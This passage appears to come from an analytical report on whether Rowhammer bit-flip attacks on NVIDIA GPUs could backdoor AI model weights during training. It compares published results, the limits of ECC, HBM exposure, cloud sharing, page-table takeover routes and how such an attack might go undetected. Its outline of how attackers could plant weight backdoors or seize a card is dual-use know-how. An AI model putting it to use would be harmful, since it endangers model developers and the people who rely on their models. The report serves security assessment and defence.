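| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | RTX 3080 laptop, A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090, Ada workstation cards |

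The paper reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, but that figure compares results from an A5000 with GPUHammer's from an A6000. On the A6000, which both attacks used, the number of flips still rose about 7,200-fold in little more than a year, to 114,488 per gigabyte.

Even on the A5000, only about one bit in 23,000 flips. Tol and colleagues found roughly eight times that share in their older DDR3 memory, yet almost all of TBT's closely spaced flips failed there. An attacker would therefore still have to choose flips that suit the memory's weak cells or move the weights. In the *GPUHammer* experiments, the victim program requested memory after the attacker had released a suitable block. A training program usually allocates memory for its weights once, at the start, and keeps them there. It also tends to use most of the card's memory, which leaves an attacker little to test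 for weak cells in advance.

### What error correction still prevents

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by recommending error-correcting code (ECC). ECC is optional on workstation cards and takes up about 6% of the memory. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% on machine-learning programs. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points out that the advice was sound for the attacks known at the time, because those attacks produced isolated single flips that ECC could repair.

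GPUThor produces so many flips that some fall close together. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 places on their four cards where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three did. NVIDIA's ECC appears to protect memory in 16-byte units. When three bits in a unit flip, the controller can treat them as a single-bit error and flip a fourth bit to correct it, and the program continues with bad data.

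The researchers repeated the attack with ECC on, using the A6000 because their cloud provider did not let them enable ECC on the other three cards. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. Both kinds of error let them take control of the computer. They could use the detected errors because the card keeps running for about ten milliseconds before it shuts down its programs. This route worked only with a common hardware protection switched off.

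This result shows that ECC can't be relied on to protect the machine, but changing weights precisely is still hard. To plant 11 chosen flips silently, an attacker would need a three-bit error for each one, and every error would also change three other bits among about four FP32 weights. The experiment found one such error in roughly half a gigabyte. Testing all 384 banks of the card at a day per bank would take more than a year, and the errors would still have to fall on useful weights. A more vulnerable card might be faster to search, but nobody has published a backdoor planted in weights on a card with ECC on.

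Errors that ECC detects are more useful for disruption. The A6000 averaged about one per hour during the attack, and each one made the card unusable until a reset. The devices in a large run wait for one another at every step, so one card failing that often could interrupt training more frequently than all the unexpected failures in the Llama 3 run combined. Operators would presumably remove the card quickly. Under NVIDIA's rules, a card counts as defective after nine such errors in one bank, and the researchers reached that point within 18 hours.

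Administrators can also watch the count of corrected errors, which should rise sharply during an attack. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. A silent corruption also does not trigger the system that retires faulty rows, so monitoring would be more likely to reveal the attacker's search for weak cells than the successful flip.

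### The memory in data-centre accelerators

None of the five GPU papers reports a Rowhammer flip in HBM on a working accelerator. The direct evidence is two negative results, from *GPUHammer*, which tested four banks on an A100, and *GPUThor*, which tested one gigabyte of HBM2 on an A30. The H100 and its successors use HBM3 or later, and none of the papers tested them or Google's TPUs.

HBM cells can also flip, however. Lin and colleagues report in *GPUHammer* that, in earlier laboratory tests with special equipment, HBM2 cells began to flip after about 20,000 accesses to a neighbouring row. The GDDR6 in their A6000 needed at least 12,300. The two memories are therefore fairly similar in physical sensitivity, so something else must explain at least part of the difference in results. HBM may have better built-in protection, or the researchers may have used access patterns that suit GDDR6 but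 not HBM.

*ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports a related effect in which accesses disturb cells along a column of the memory array. All four HBM2 chips tested had bit flips. Disturbed memory had 1.61 times as many errors as idle memory after one second without a refresh, and 2.43 times as many after four seconds. Memory in normal use refreshes every row within a few dozen milliseconds, so this is evidence of a physical weakness but not of a working attack.

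Newer HBM has error correction inside the memory chip, in addition to any in the accelerator. It hides single flips from software, so a test that finds no errors may still have caused some. Like other ECC, it can fail when several bits flip at once. The HBM3 standard also includes a command that gives a chip extra time to refresh threatened rows. But Hu and colleagues note that the standard for DDR5 main memory includes the same command, and that processors with DDR5 do not use it. A feature's presence in the standard is therefore weak evidence that a particular machine is protected.

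The A6000's history is a good reason not to rely on negative results. In 2025, two flips per bank suggested that GDDR6 was highly resistant, but a year later the same model had more than 14,000 per bank. Different A6000s also varied by a factor of 17 in the *GDDRHammer* tests, so a test of one card is weak evidence about thousands of others. An attack that works on one product may also fail on a closely related one. The A10 and the laptop RTX 3080 had no flips, although their processors are from the same family as those in GPUThor's four vulnerable cards.

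*GPUBreach* points out that NVIDIA's security notice lists several generations that may be affected, from Ampere, which includes the A6000, to the newer Blackwell. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA published updated guidance in August 2026, after GPUThor. The recommendations now include ECC, limits on which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach, monitoring of memory errors, and restrictions on untrusted programs, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*. Restricting untrusted programs does not depend on the type of memory.

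Some training programs save accelerator memory by keeping the optimizer state, including the master weights, in the computer's main memory. An attacker could then use the older and better-developed Rowhammer techniques for main memory, so the lack of a working attack on HBM would do little to protect such a run. Lin and colleagues note in *GPUThor* that researchers have defeated ECC in DDR3 and DDR4 and the built-in error correction of some DDR5 chips.

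### Who shares the machine

All of these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. The attacker can tamper with another customer's data directly only if the attacker's own data is in the same memory bank. Lin and colleagues assume a cloud service where several customers take turns on one card and keep their data in its memory between turns.

This arrangement is unlikely in a frontier training run, which produces a leading developer's newest and largest model. Such a run needs nearly all the memory and computing power of every device it uses. The devices work in step, so sharing part of one with another customer would delay the thousands of others. Developers therefore generally reserve whole machines, and the largest runs usually take up all or a large part of a cluster.

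Cloud providers can also separate customers who share a card. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides the memory so that different customers never use the same bank, and its Confidential Computing mode gives one customer the entire card. Lin and colleagues conclude that either would stop their attack on another customer's data, although they did not test other kinds of Rowhammer attack in those settings.

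Smaller training jobs are less likely to have the hardware to themselves. A company that fine-tunes a public model may rent one workstation card, possibly a shared one. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that offered the A6000 and A4000 with error correction (ECC) off by default. Such a job could give an attacker vulnerable memory without error correction, known starting weights and no sharding. The attacker would still have difficulty finding the right victim at the right time, as the reviewers of *DeepVenom* noted. University clusters that run many users' programs on the same machines raise similar concerns.

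A machine with only one customer may still run untrusted programs. An organization may have hundreds of employees with ordinary accounts on its cluster, and training software uses many packages written by others. A malicious package could run next to the training program without administrator rights. In many cases it could alter the training program's data directly, since it would run under the same account. Rowhammer is useful only when the operating system keeps the attacker's program separate from the training program.

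A few projects train models across volunteers' computers. An outsider can join as a volunteer and have full control of their own device, including the part of the model's weights stored on it. They do not need Rowhammer because they can write to the device's memory directly.

### From choosing bits to controlling a machine

GPUBreach, GeForge, GDDRHammer and GPUThor target page tables instead of the weights. A page table maps a program's virtual addresses to physical ones, which determines what memory the program can use. If a bit flip makes an entry in the attacker's page table point to the wrong place, the attacker may be able to edit the table itself. The attacker can then read and write any part of the card's memory with ordinary instructions.

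This requires far less precision than a backdoor made of bit flips. Nine of the 34 flips in *GPUBreach* were suitable, and one was enough. After testing the memory, the attacker gained control of the card in less than 20 seconds. Hu and colleagues needed 63.2 seconds on average to gain access to all of the computer's main memory too.

Whether an attack can spread from the graphics card to the rest of the computer depends partly on the IOMMU, which limits the main memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default on many computers, as Schneier (2026) notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. GPUBreach takes over the computer even when the IOMMU is on, by exploiting errors in NVIDIA's driver.

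An attacker with this kind of access no longer faces most of the obstacles to a bit-flip backdoor. The attacker can read the current weights on the machine, so does not need a substitute model or an old checkpoint. The attacker can also write any value to any master weight there, whether or not the memory cell holding it is weak, and can repeat the change whenever training erodes it. ECC does not prevent these changes, because the hardware calculates correct check bits for data written in the normal way. The attacker can change the program as well. In *GPUBreach*, altering one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%.

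The remaining obstacle is scale. A server in the Llama 3 cluster holds eight accelerators, so controlling one server gives direct access to about 0.05% of the master weights. The attacker could influence the rest by sending false gradients, which the run would combine with those from other devices, or by using the server to break into other machines. Whether either would succeed depends on the checks in the training program and the security of the network, which the four Rowhammer papers do not examine. Each demonstrated control of a single computer, and none attacked a training run.

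Page-table attacks are therefore the more credible way for Rowhammer to threaten a large run, at least on vulnerable hardware. The bit flip is a small part of such an attack. Once it has given the attacker access, they are in much the same position as someone who has stolen an administrator's password, and access controls matter more than which weights have changed.

### The public record

As of early October 2026, no bit-flip attack on a real training run is publicly known. Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, an article on the GDDRHammer results, that Rowhammer of any kind had not appeared outside research. This is a trade journalist's statement rather than the result of an investigation, but none of the later papers on GPU attacks mentions a real victim.

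Reports on large runs offer some further evidence. Meta attributed 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run to faulty accelerators, 72 to their HBM3 memory and six to silent data corruption, and reported no attack. DeepSeek reported that no sudden rise in the loss forced it to return to an earlier checkpoint while training DeepSeek-V3.

A successful backdoor could easily be missing from these records, because it would leave the loss almost unchanged. A failed attempt could also look like one of the many ordinary memory faults. Engineers who find a faulty accelerator normally replace it and restart from a checkpoint, without asking whether someone caused the fault. This would remove a recent flip, but also much of the evidence of an attack.
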